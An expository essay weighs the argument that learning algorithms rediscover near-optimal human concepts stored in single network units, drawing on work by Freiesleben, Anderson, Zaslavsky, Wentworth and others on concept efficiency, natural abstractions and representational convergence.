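# The claim that learning algorithms will rediscover human concepts, and what it implies for interpreting neural network units

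## What the claim says and the argument built on it

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. Training produces a large set of numbers that nobody chose by hand, so researchers who want to know how a network arrives at its outputs have to investigate it afterward. This field is called interpretability. Some researchers hope to understand a network part by part, finding, for example, that one part stands for wheels and another for fur. One proposed reason to expect such recognizable parts is that human concepts (categories such as "wheel" or "bird", which a person can apply to cases and use in reasoning) are about as good as concepts can be, so any sufficiently capable learner will rediscover them.

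The claim in this form comes from its critics. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) discussed researchers who hold that single elements of a network have natural counterparts in the world, which become evident only after long scrutiny. A footnote gave these researchers' reasoning, which is that the algorithm learns human concepts because using them is the only way to predict well on the tasks in question. In the version published in *Minds and Machines* in 2024, Freiesleben and colleagues moved this reasoning into the main text and reworded it. There they described the intuition that "human representations are near-optimal to perform prediction tasks" and that learning algorithms will eventually rediscover them, which they find unlikely.

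The later wording is easier to believe than the earlier one, but it gives less reason to expect human concepts in a network. If human concepts are the only way to predict well, a network that predicts well must have them. If they are merely near-optimal, a quite different set of concepts might predict equally well, and the network might have that set instead.

Neither version cites anyone who holds the view, so it is best treated as a reconstruction. Olah and colleagues (2020) come closest to holding it in *Zoom In*, which proposed that networks contain meaningful features, that interpretable circuits connect these features, and that similar features and circuits appear across different models. *Zoom In* suggested that single neurons and even single weights deserve serious study, and described its circuits as "meaningful algorithms corresponding to facts about the world". Freiesleben (2023),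 in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, called Olah and colleagues perhaps the strongest proponents of the idea that single units store concepts.

Even the three claims in *Zoom In* match the argument only loosely. The claim about similarity across models compares networks with other networks, and in an interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah likened the agreement to the shared anatomy of animals. The three claims do not include the idea that human concepts are near-optimal. In the claim about features, as a summary of *Zoom In* puts it, features correspond to "directions", and a direction can involve many units at once. Perhaps nobody holds the whole argument exactly as the critics wrote it, but it still matters because people act on parts of it. Freiesleben points out that some methods already build explanations for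 end users on the assumption that units represent human concepts.

### Units, activations, training and loss

A unit in a neural network multiplies each of its numerical inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function to produce its activation. A common function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. In networks that process images, "unit" can also mean a channel, which repeats one such calculation across the whole image. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next.

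Training sets the network's weights. The network makes predictions for examples with known answers, and a loss function turns its errors into a single number, such as the average squared difference between prediction and answer. Gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that should lower the loss, and the process repeats many times.

An ordinary loss of this kind depends only on the network's outputs, so it has no term that rewards a unit for representing something a person could name. If units do come to represent such things, it is a by-product of predicting well, and the argument about human concepts is meant to explain why we should expect it.

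### A model with readable parts and a model without

Freiesleben and colleagues call a model elementwise representational if each of its variables, relations and parameters stands for something in the phenomenon. In Newton's description of the Earth and the Moon, for example, the variables describe the two bodies, the equation describes their attraction, and the parameters are their masses and the gravitational constant. A scientist can look at one part of such a model and draw a conclusion about the corresponding part of the world.

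Their worked example is humbler. A researcher wants to know how language skill relates to skill in mathematics, and has data on Portuguese pupils with grades from 0 to 20 and some thirty other attributes such as age and parents' education. Freiesleben and colleagues first fit a straight line:

$$\hat{m}(x) = 10.46 + 0.77x$$

Here *x* is the pupil's grade in Portuguese minus the average grade of 12.55. The intercept means that a pupil who is average in Portuguese can expect 10.46 in mathematics, and the slope means that each further point in Portuguese goes with another 0.77 points in mathematics. The 95% confidence interval for the slope is 0.63 to 0.91, so the researcher can also say how sure she is about the association, provided that a straight line describes it fairly well.

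Then they train a network with three layers on all the attributes. In the version that Freiesleben and colleagues gave in 2024, it has this form:

$$\hat{m}(x) = W_3\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x+b_1)+b_2\big)+b_3$$

Now *x* is the whole list of attributes, the *W*s are tables of weights and the *b*s are biases. The first table alone has 31 rows and 31 columns, or 961 numbers. The network predicts better than the line, with a mean squared error of 8.9 on pupils it has not seen, compared with 16.0. But nobody can say what any one of the 961 numbers represents. A large weight may raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the rest of the network.

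The comparison somewhat overstates the network's advantage, because the line uses only one attribute. A linear model with all of them reaches 12.4, so about half of the improvement comes from the extra information, and that model's coefficients can still be interpreted. Taking square roots gives a typical error of about 3.5 grade points for the larger linear model and about 3.0 for the network, so keeping the model legible adds about half a grade point of error in this small example. Nobody would expect the difference to stay so small on images or speech.

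Elementwise representationality requires each element to have a fixed meaning once the rest of the model is in place. That meaning can depend on the other elements, just as the slope of 0.77 would change if another attribute were added to the equation. For the network's weights, no such meaning is apparent even when the rest of the model is fixed. Freiesleben and colleagues also treat the property as one end of a scale. For example, the linear model contains a noise term that stands for nothing in particular, and physicists still argue over what the wave function represents.

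They conclude that a network represents its phenomenon only as a whole, through its input-output function, and they call this holistic representationality. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) adopts the same contrast. Anyone who wants to interpret a network piece by piece has to show that the correspondence reappears at a higher level, where units represent concepts even though single weights represent nothing.

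### The argument, step by step

Written out, the argument needs four premises.

1. Near-optimality: human concepts are close to the best available for the tasks and environment people face.
2. Rediscovery: a learning algorithm that performs such tasks well will arrive at the same concepts.
3. Location: each learned concept sits in its own unit, or in another single, identifiable part of the network.
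4. Functional role: that part does the concept's work, so that changing it changes what the concept contributes to the prediction.
5. Conclusion: by reading the units, people can learn about the phenomenon that the network models.

Each step of the argument can fail even if the earlier steps hold. For example, a network might not rediscover human concepts even if they are near-optimal, because other concepts could score just as well. Freiesleben imagines a network that has to tell sweaters from shoes. It might use the object's shape, pleats and shoelaces, a fabric texture that people never pay attention to, or an incidental feature of the photographs. People also need the concept of a shoe to buy, tie and talk about shoes, whereas the network is trained only to predict the label.

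A network can learn a human concept without giving it a unit of its own. Suppose a network has learned exactly the concepts "wheel" and "window", and that two numbers, *a* and *b*, record how strongly each is present. It could store *a* in one unit and *b* in another, or *a + b* in one and *a + 2b* in the other. In the second case, the next layer can recover *b* by subtracting the first activation from the second, and *a* by doubling the first and subtracting the second. Layers already compute weighted sums like these, so the predictions need not change. But a person who inspects the units will find that each responds to both wheels and windows.

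A unit that responds to only one concept may still be unnecessary to the network's performance. It could respond to wheels and only to wheels while later layers give it a weight of zero, or while a dozen other units carry the same information. Switching it off would then leave the network as good at recognising cars as before.

Finally, the conclusion can mislead even if all four premises hold. A well-known classifier told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Suppose that a single unit in such a network stood for snow and drove the prediction "wolf". The unit would represent a human concept, and the network would use it. Someone who read the unit correctly would learn how the model sorts pictures, and something about where people photograph wolves, but very little about wolves. Ordinary training picks up associations in the data, whether or not they reflect causes. *Deep Neural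 Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) argues more broadly against the last step. It holds that applying a generic network with minimal theoretical constraints falls short of the conditions for scientific representation, though architectural choices based on theory can help to meet them.

The four premises are therefore less likely to be true together than any one of them is alone. If someone gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it were true, the chance that all four were true would be about 41%. They would still have to show that the conclusion follows from the premises.

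Finding a human concept in an image classifier is also weak evidence that the concept is near-optimal. Image classifiers usually learn from labels that people supplied, so the training data already contains human categories. For example, a network may have acquired "bird" from thousands of pictures labelled "bird".

Freiesleben and colleagues direct most of their own objections at location and functional role. Standard training does not enforce any correspondence between elements and concepts, and some training methods work against it. Dropout, for example, switches off random units during training so that the network cannot rely on any single one. They regard networks as built for distributed representation, in which many units together record one thing.

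### Two tests of representation

Much of the literature is vague about what would count against the claim that a unit "represents" a concept. Freiesleben proposed two conditions that a part of a model must meet to represent a concept. The part must coactivate with the concept, meaning it is active when an instance of the concept is present. It must also have the concept's functional role, meaning that removing or manipulating the part removes or changes the concept's effect on the prediction.

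The variable for mass in Newton's law of gravity counts as representing mass, since a larger value leads to the prediction of a stronger pull on other bodies. Part of a network would represent addition if it became active whenever the network added, and if removing it left the network unable to solve sums that it used to solve. These two conditions are based on what it means for a person to have a concept. Someone who has the concept of a metro can tell that Munich and London each have one, and a child who has the concept of addition can solve sums that are new to her. Both conditions can be met to different degrees, so representation comes in degrees too.

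Taken literally, the two tests are still slightly too easy to pass. A part that is always active, and on which the whole network depends, would pass both, because it would be active during addition and removing it would disable addition along with everything else. A stricter version would also require that the part be inactive when the concept is absent, and that unrelated abilities survive its removal.

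Freiesleben's definition of a human concept is also broad. A concept is human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, so recent concepts such as "smartphone" count. A pattern that a researcher finds in a network therefore becomes a human concept as soon as the researcher names it and explains it to a colleague. This makes the rediscovery claim very hard to refute unless someone fixes the list of concepts before examining the network.

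### Freiesleben's three assumptions

Freiesleben started from a story he found widespread among machine-learning researchers. According to this story, networks now do things that only people could do before, and people do these things with concepts, so networks must have developed the same concepts, which must be somewhere in the network. The inference that networks must have developed the same concepts relies on an unstated assumption of near-optimality, or something stronger. Freiesleben divided the story into three assumptions and judged each one.

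He accepts that networks work well, meaning that they come close to the optimal predictor, the function from inputs to outputs with the lowest expected error for a given loss and data distribution. The standard theorems of statistical learning do not guarantee this for models as flexible as neural networks, so he relies on the networks' practical record with images, text, speech and tables. He limits this judgment to settings where the data distribution stays the same, and even there he allows for failures like the snow example.

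He finds the evidence mixed on whether networks learn human concepts. Engineers routinely reuse a network trained on one task for another and get good results with little new data, which would be hard to explain if the network had learned only accidental patterns in its first dataset. This shows that its concepts are general, but not that they are human. As evidence that some are human, he cites experiments in which shifting a network's activations towards a human concept, such as the colour red, changes how it classifies fire engines. As evidence against, he cites images that a network misclassifies after changes no person can see. He concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some others, and speculates that there are more useful concepts that people do not use than ones they do.

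Freiesleben is most sceptical that single units store concepts. He argues that the units researchers have proposed often coactivate only weakly with their concepts and do not share the concepts' functional role. He reports that Räz, who examined much the same methods, found their evidence compelling but also wanted further methods. Freiesleben would change his mind if he saw a network whose units coactivate with human concepts and which loses the concepts' function when someone removes those units. His verdict mostly concerns networks that learn from labelled examples. He expects more from models that generate images or text, because he thinks producing a thing takes a richer set of concepts than classifying it.

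None of the three assumptions tests near-optimality itself. Freiesleben discusses it only briefly, toward the end, where he allows that human concepts may be conventions of social groups and not the result of performing any particular task. If so, learning to do a task well would not make an algorithm especially likely to arrive at them.

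## Whether human concepts are close to optimal

Concepts can be close to optimal only by some standard, and the premise that human concepts are near-optimal does not include one. The best concepts for prediction minimize a person's errors about things she has not yet observed. The best concepts for communication let a listener work out what a speaker means from a vocabulary small enough for both to learn. The best concepts for a living creature serve its particular needs without overloading its memory.

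These standards can conflict. Someone who wants to predict which mushrooms are poisonous does best with a separate concept for each species. Two foragers who have to warn each other need names they can both apply at a glance. A person who picks mushrooms once a year may do best with a single concept of "toadstools" to avoid, which groups edible species with deadly ones but is easy to remember and makes her miss only a few meals.

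Ordinary training rewards a network only for accurate prediction. If human concepts were close to optimal for conversation, or for an animal with a human body and appetites, the premise would be true in that sense, but this would give little reason to expect a network to learn the same concepts.

### Categories and codes that suit the environment

The psychologist John Anderson gave perhaps the most direct argument that human categories are good for prediction. His method, rational analysis, works out what an ideal system would do in a given environment and then checks whether people do the same. In *The Adaptive Nature of Human Categorization* (1991), he supposed that people sort things into categories in order to predict features they cannot yet see. For an object with observed features *F*, the ideal system predicts an unseen feature *j* like this:

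$$P(j \mid F) = \sum_k P(k \mid F)\,P(j \mid k)$$

Here *k* runs over the categories. Suppose a shape at dusk has an 80% chance of being a bird and a 20% chance of being a bat. Birds lay eggs and bats do not, so the chance that the animal lays eggs is 80%.

The ideal system also has to determine which categories to have. It either adds each new object to an existing category or starts a new one, balancing how well the object's features fit with a prior that favors large categories. For example, suppose it has sorted four objects into a group of three and a group of one. With one natural setting of the model, the fifth object has a 60% chance of joining the larger group, a 20% chance of joining the smaller one and a 20% chance of starting its own, before its features are taken into account.

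Anderson's model reproduced many results from experiments on how people learn categories, which is evidence that people categorise roughly as an ideal predictor would. But what counts as ideal depends on his assumptions about the environment. He assumed that categories do not overlap, which is true of species because they do not interbreed. This assumption suits animals better than people, since one person can be a nurse, a mother and a Dane. Many of the experiments also used artificial items that participants learned to sort in a single session, so they are only indirect evidence about whether "bird" or "furniture" is better than the alternatives.

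Research on perception supports a similar idea at a lower level. In 1961 Horace Barlow proposed that the nervous system removes redundancy from sensory signals. Neighbouring points in a natural scene usually have similar brightness, so a code that transmits each point separately wastes capacity. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field tested a version of this proposal by having a program search for a code that could rebuild small patches of natural photographs with only a few of its elements active at a time. Their criterion didn't refer to brains, but the resulting elements responded to short edges at particular places and angles, much as cells in the primary visual cortex do.

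Edges are much simpler than wheels and birds. Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, tried to extend the idea to more complex features. They built an 11-layer network in which each layer applies fixed filters to its input and then keeps only the combinations of outputs that vary most across images. The network learned from 10,000 photographs without labels or a task.

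Passi and colleagues tested whether people could recognise what the network had learned. They collected the photographs that activated a channel most and those that activated it least. Participants saw 24 photographs from one of these groups and chose which of two further sets matched them. They were right 87% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%. The figure was 68% for an untrained network and 96% for a network trained with labels on a million images.

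This only partly answers the worry that networks contain human categories just because people supplied the labels. The photographs still came from ImageNet, which people assembled by searching for named categories. Participants can also match two sets of pictures by texture or overall shape without having a concept they could name or reason with.

### What natural selection favours

In his essay *Natural Kinds* (1969), the philosopher W. V. Quine offered an evolutionary reason to expect human concepts to fit the world. Learning from experience depends on a sense of which things are alike. Someone who has seen a thousand green emeralds expects the next one to be green. But the same observations equally support expecting it to be "grue", a term Nelson Goodman invented that applies to things examined before some future date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. People expect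 green because green things seem to them to belong together.

Quine asked why this inborn sense of similarity should match nature well enough for such predictions to succeed. He credited natural selection, since creatures whose sense of similarity gave them false expectations tended to die before they reproduced. Natural kinds are groupings, such as gold or water, whose members share many properties for a common reason. If the human sense of similarity roughly follows natural kinds, then concepts built on it should predict well.

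Quine's own conclusion was more modest than the claim that human concepts are close to optimal. He thought that colour is prominent in our sense of similarity and helped our ancestors find food, but matters little in a description of the universe at large. He also thought that science advances partly by replacing everyday similarity with better standards. Biologists, for example, stopped counting whales as fish. In each such replacement, the earlier human concept was not the best available.

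His explanation is also a problem for the rediscovery premise. If people's sense of similarity comes from a long history of selection, a network that starts from random weights lacks it and has to get an equivalent from its architecture or training data.

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues instead that natural selection usually favors perception tuned directly to survival and reproduction over accurate perception. *The Interface Theory of Perception* (Hoffman, Singh and Prakash, 2015) compares perception to the icons on a computer desktop, which help people use the machine by hiding its circuits.

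Accurate perception can be a disadvantage. Suppose that pools contain one, two, three or four units of water. An animal gets 10 points from a pool with two or three units and nothing from the others, because one unit is too little to help and four are enough to drown in. The animal can see only two colours. If it sees red for the two smaller amounts and green for the two larger ones, each colour is worth 5 points on average, so the colours don't help it to choose. If it sees green for the middle amounts and red for the extremes, it can pick a pool worth 10 points whenever there is one, and it will outcompete an animal whose colours show the quantity of water.

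The example relies on a single, fixed payoff. In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke and colleagues (2022) simulated the evolution of creatures whose goals changed while their perceptual system stayed the same. Accurate perception did better as the number of goals grew. An animal that must also decide whether it can wade across the pool gets little help from colours that only indicate whether to drink. People use their concepts for a wide range of purposes, so this reply applies especially to them.

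Even if Hoffman is right, human concepts could still be close to optimal for human payoffs. But there would then be no reason to expect a network with different payoffs to learn them. His argument therefore weakens the premise that learning algorithms will rediscover human concepts more than it weakens the claim that those concepts are close to optimal.

### The information bottleneck

None of these arguments measures how close to optimal a set of concepts is. The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 1999, offers a way to do so. It looks for the categories that minimise this expression:

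$$I(X;Z) - \beta I(Z;Y)$$

For colour words, *X* is the colour the speaker has in mind, *Z* is the word she says, and *Y* is the shade the listener is trying to identify. *I* is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

The term *I(X;Z)* is the complexity of the vocabulary. It is zero if the speaker uses one word for everything, and it grows as her words distinguish more colours. *I(Z;Y)* is accuracy, meaning how much information the word gives the listener about the shade. Accuracy has a minus sign because the aim is to minimise the whole expression, and higher accuracy is better. The number β sets how many bits of complexity one bit of accuracy is worth.

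The word carries information about the shade only through the colour in the speaker's mind, so accuracy can never exceed complexity. If β is 1 or less, every vocabulary therefore scores zero or more, and none can beat a single word for everything, which scores zero. When β is above 1, a larger vocabulary can do better, but it won't always. For example, if a two-word vocabulary has 1 bit of complexity and 0.9 bits of accuracy, it scores 1 − 0.927 = 0.073 at β = 1.03, which is worse than a single word. At β = 1.2 it scores 1 − 1.08 = −0.08, which is better.

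### Colour names in 111 languages

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, used this measure to test whether colour vocabularies are efficient. Most of their data came from the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips. They added similar data for English and calculated how often speakers of each language used each word for each chip.

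To score a language, they also needed to know what a speaker has in mind when she sees a chip and how often people need to talk about each colour. They modelled what she has in mind as a narrow probability distribution around the chip's position in CIELAB, a standard model of human colour perception in which distances between nearby colours reflect how different they look. They estimated how often people need to talk about each colour from the naming data itself, using one distribution for all languages, and checked the results on languages left out of the estimate.

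Each value of β has a best possible naming system, and together these systems form a limit that no language can pass. Zaslavsky and colleagues gave each language the β at which it comes closest to the limit and measured the remaining gap, which averaged 0.18 bits. They also compared each language with 39 hypothetical variants, made by shifting its whole pattern of names around the hue circle. The real system was more efficient than all its variants in 93% of the languages, and more efficient than most of them in the other 7%.

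The fitted values of β averaged 1.03, with a standard deviation of only 0.01, but the best system changes a great deal within this narrow range. As β rises, new colour categories appear roughly in the order that Berlin and Kay proposed in 1969 for the evolution of colour vocabularies. Differences in β therefore account for much of the variation between languages. For example, Agarabi and Dyimini both have six main colour categories, but speakers of Dyimini agree more about which colours are blue, and Dyimini has a slightly higher β in the theory.

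The fit is imperfect. According to the theory, a language with very few colour terms should have one for yellow, but real languages of this kind mainly distinguish black, white and red. The results also depend on the estimate of how often people need to refer to each colour. When Zaslavsky and colleagues assumed that people need to refer to all colours equally often, the efficiency gap rose only to 0.24, but the mismatch between real and ideal naming patterns roughly doubled, from 0.18 to 0.39, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match.

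Colour might be a special case, since it involves only a few perceptual dimensions. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues, 2019) therefore studied Dutch and French names for 192 household containers, such as bottles and boxes. The data came from a 2017 study by White and colleagues, in which people named the containers and 65 Dutch speakers sorted them into piles. The 2019 paper treated containers as similar if many of these speakers had put them in the same pile. The gap from the optimum was 0.16 for speakers who knew only Dutch and 0.18 for those who knew only French. Both languages were more efficient than all 10,000 hypothetical systems made by shuffling the containers among the names.

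### Many systems can be near-optimal

This is good evidence that human vocabularies are near-optimal for communication, but it also shows that different sets of concepts can be near-optimal. All the languages in the colour study are close to the limit, yet their speakers divide up the colours differently. A language with only one colour word would be exactly optimal at β = 1, and a language with a different word for every chip would be optimal at a very high β.

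Two systems can also both be close to the optimum and still group things very differently. In the container study, shuffling the Dutch names raised the gap from the optimum only from 0.16 to an average of 0.29 bits, but it raised the mismatch with the ideal naming pattern from 0.11 to 0.59.

Artificial learners also differ in the colour categories they develop. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) reports that Chaabouni and colleagues' artificial agents developed categories that differ somewhat from human ones. In a similar experiment a year later, neural agents developed systems that were both efficient and similar to human ones.

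Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, gave language models random colour vocabularies to learn and pass on repeatedly. The vocabularies became more efficient, as they do in such experiments with people. But only one model, Gemini 2.0, reproduced the wide range of solutions found among people, while the others settled on simple vocabularies. To predict which efficient system a learner will reach, we would need to know which differences it can perceive, how often it needs each distinction, and how much complexity it can handle.

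### Do language models compress better than people?

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that human concepts are inefficient and those of language models are closer to optimal. They used classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture, birds and fruit. The data include ratings of how typical each item is of its category. For example, a robin is rated a more typical bird than a bat. They compared these data with more than 40 language models of up to 72 billion parameters.

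A language model represents a word as a long list of numbers, its embedding, which can be treated as a position in space. Shani and colleagues used k-means, a procedure for finding compact clusters, to group the items by their embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories. They then measured how well the clusters matched the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the revised version of the study, the average was about 0.45 for the embeddings at a model's input and about 0.55 for the best layer inside the model.

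The size of this agreement is hard to determine. An appendix to the revised version repeats a table from the first version that lists input-level scores for individual models. None of the scores is above 0.29, many are below 0.1, and a few are at or below chance, so the average of 0.45 clearly does not come from that table.

In English, agreement did not increase with model size. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, which matched or beat models a hundred times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe, much older and simpler embedding methods, did about as well as current models. If better predictors came steadily closer to human concepts, we would expect larger models to do better. They did when Shani and colleagues translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, which the researchers attribute to smaller models having been trained on too little text in those languages.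 During OLMo-7B's training, agreement rose quickly at first and then more slowly.

The models matched human judgments of typicality less well. For most models, the correlation between an item's typicality and its closeness to the category in the embedding space was below 0.2. But Word2Vec's correlations were between 0.35 and 0.44 on the three datasets, so text contains at least some information about typicality.

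To compare efficiency, Shani and colleagues adapted the information bottleneck. They had no separate variable *Y* for what a category should tell its user, so they rewarded categories whose members lie close together:

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta \cdot \text{distortion}$$

A lower score is better, and they set β to 1. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group. Complexity depends on the number of items, |*X*|, and the number in each group, |*C*<sub>c</sub>|:

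$$I(X;C) = \log_2|X| - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_c |C_c|\log_2|C_c|$$

For eight items in two groups of four, the first term is log₂ 8 = 3. Each group contributes 4 × log₂ 4 = 8 to the sum, so the second term is 16/8 = 2, and the complexity is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. Picking out one item from eight takes three yes-or-no questions and picking out one from four takes two, so knowing the group saves one question. The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, so a group containing a robin, a sparrow, a chair and a hammer is as complex as a group of four birds, and only the distortion term can differ between them.

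The models' clusters scored lower than the human categories on all three datasets. Shani and colleagues concluded that language models compress more aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" representations that preserve nuance and help them reason flexibly.

However, the comparison favours the models. Distortion depends on the positions of the items, and Shani and colleagues apparently scored the human categories in each model's own embedding space, since they describe no separate space based on human judgments. K-means searches for the grouping that minimises squared distances in that embedding space, so it would be surprising if human categories beat it with the same number of groups.

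Suppose a model places "owl" at 0 on a line, "bat" at 1, "robin" at 10 and "butterfly" at 11, perhaps because texts mention owls and bats at night and robins and butterflies in gardens. K-means groups the owl with the bat and the robin with the butterfly, which gives a distortion of 0.25. A person who groups the two birds together and the other two animals together gets a distortion of 25. Both groupings have a complexity of 1 bit, so their total scores are 1.25 and 26. If the line instead reflected anatomy, with the owl at 0, the robin at 1, the bat at 10 and the butterfly at 11, the person's grouping would score 1.25 and the owl-bat grouping would score 26.

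Other results in the same study suggest that a low score is a poor indicator of good concepts. Embeddings from a model's input had lower scores than embeddings from its inner layers, even though the inner layers matched human categories more closely. Among 13 models, the score had no significant correlation with performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a modest relationship, but these results give little reason to think human categories would be better for prediction if they were more compact in this sense.

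### How both studies can be right

The colour study measured how well people's words summarise colours as people see them, whereas in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani and colleagues measured how well people's categories summarise words as a language model arranges them. The same categories can do well on one test and badly on the other. The studies also compared human categories with different alternatives. The case for calling human colour names near-optimal is that they beat their shifted variants, though they too lose to the ideal system in their own space, by 0.18 bits on average. Shani and colleagues compared human categories with clusters made to suit the space in which both were scored.

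There is therefore good evidence that colour words are close to optimal for communication between people who perceive things in the same way, and some evidence that names of containers are too. The argument about networks depends on human concepts being close to optimal for predicting the world, which neither study tested. Anderson's work comes closer to testing this, but it relies on his assumptions about the environment.

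Efficiency would lead a network to human concepts only if the network's measure of similarity already roughly matched people's. A fairer comparison would score human categories and model clusters in a space built from human judgments, such as the one from the container-sorting task. It would then score both on how well they predict facts that neither people nor models used to form them.

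## Why different learners might arrive at the same concepts

Training rewards a network only for its outputs, and very different internal workings can produce the same outputs. Suppose a program plays a game on a six-by-six board whose squares it can flip between black and white. It scores a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. One program might contain a separate rule for each of the 36 squares, while another might have the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" and need only two rules. Both play perfectly, so nobody could tell them apart by watching the game.

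An argument for rediscovery therefore needs more than the premise that learners predict well. A tight limit on memory, for example, would favour the program with two rules.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The researcher John Wentworth appeals to the structure of the world in his natural abstraction hypothesis, which combines three claims. Abstractability is the claim that the world allows short summaries, because only a little of the information about a thing matters at a distance. For example, an astronomer can predict a planet's path by treating its star as a single point with a mass. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of learners will come to use them too. Abstractability doesn't guarantee the other two claims, since the world could allow excellent summaries that people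 have never found, or that people have found but other learners do without.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when one learner's concepts are sure to translate into another's. They describe concepts as latent variables, which are quantities that a model uses to explain its observations without observing them directly. Take the air in a closed room that has settled at one temperature. Let *X*₁ be the detailed state of the air by the window, *X*₂ the state of the air by the door, and Λ the temperature. The temperature then meets two conditions:

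$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable a natural latent if it meets two conditions, mediation and redundancy. In the example of a room's temperature, mediation means that someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about the air by the door from the air by the window. Redundancy means that either sample of air is enough to work out the temperature.

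Many variables either explain everything that the parts of a system have in common or can be learned from any single part, but not both. The bias of a loaded die explains everything that separate rolls have in common, but a single roll doesn't reveal it. The colour of a bicycle is visible in any small patch of a photograph of its frame, but it doesn't explain everything the patches have in common, because they also share the same lighting.

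Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, and each has a latent variable that meets the mediation condition. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice can be sure her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is a natural latent. If Alice's variable is the temperature, each sample of air reveals it. Bob's variable must capture everything the samples have in common, so it determines the temperature. The converse holds because Bob could use the complete state of the air by the window as his variable. Alice's variable can be a function of that only if the air by the window is enough to reveal it, and the same goes for the air by the door.

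This last step also shows that the theorem doesn't guarantee that Bob has a separate concept of temperature. If his variable is a record of every molecule by the window, a translation exists because someone could calculate the temperature from the record, even if Bob never does. A limit on Bob's memory might rule out such a record, but the theorem doesn't include such a limit.

The theorem also doesn't determine which human concepts are natural latents. Either a beak or a feathered wing is usually enough to show that an animal is a bird, so "bird" roughly meets the redundancy condition. But it fails the mediation condition, because among birds, webbed feet still make a flat bill more likely. "Duck" explains that connection better, but webbed feet alone don't distinguish a duck from a gull. Wentworth and Lorell note that natural latents don't always exist and that the interesting ones are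 usually approximate.

### Learners with other senses and other goals

Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis argue that when learners share concepts, it is mostly because they are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera will not form a concept of blue. A program that sees a board of black and white squares can do without the concept "top half" if it has plenty of memory. Concepts also depend on goals. A program that scores points for white squares around the edge of the board and black squares in the middle will have a use for "edge" and "middle" but not for "top half", even if it has the same memory and sees the same board as a program that does use "top half".

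One reply is to have the two programs play each other. Each then has to predict the other's moves, so it benefits from learning the other's concepts. A network trained on human text similarly has to predict what people write. But it then learns human concepts because people use them, whether or not the concepts are good.

Defenders of the hypothesis also concede that a system could model the world without natural abstractions, but say that it would need enormous amounts of computing power or data. This is plausible, and every real learner is limited in both to some extent, but it makes the hypothesis a matter of degree. A network with billions of parameters can represent many distinctions that would take a person too much effort, and we can't tell from this argument how many it will learn.

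A third reply is that having a concept is different from being able to learn it. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but they recognise it as a distinct thing when they first encounter it. People have even learned concepts that honeybees have, which use a waggle dance to tell one another about food more than about 40 metres away. Critics answer that people who specifically wanted to understand bees had to study them for years to understand the dance. The defenders' reply is also too weak for interpreting a network's units, because nobody will find a concept there that the network could learn but hasn't.

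Wentworth and Lorell assume that both learners can agree on how to divide their observations into parts. Defenders sometimes say that the theory doesn't have to assume that some things are objectively similar, because natural latents are defined by probabilities alone, but agreement on the parts is itself a substantial assumption. A person looking at a street sees people and cars, whereas an image network receives a grid of pixels.

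### Many tasks, large models and simple solutions

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, the shadows are the pictures and sentences a network is trained on. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, challenged the hypothesis on technical grounds, but its theoretical arguments can be assessed separately from the measurements.

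One argument is that fewer representations are good enough for ten tasks than for any one of them, because a representation that is good enough for all ten must be good enough for each. This is true, but the representations that remain need not resemble one another, just as two houses can meet all of a buyer's requirements and still be at opposite ends of town.

Another argument is that if there is a single best representation, a larger model is more likely to come close to it. The argument depends mainly on that condition. A larger model can also fit the same data in more ways, as Huh and colleagues recognise, so without a single best representation, greater size could make models less alike.

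Huh and colleagues also rely on simplicity. Networks tend to fit their data in simple ways, and the researchers think this tendency grows stronger as networks get larger. This is their most important argument, because it would explain why a large network doesn't use 36 separate rules when two would do. But which solution is simplest depends on the learner. Many image networks apply the same small filters across the whole picture, which makes repeating textures easy to detect. Two such networks could agree on a solution based on texture, while a person finds it easier to go by shape.

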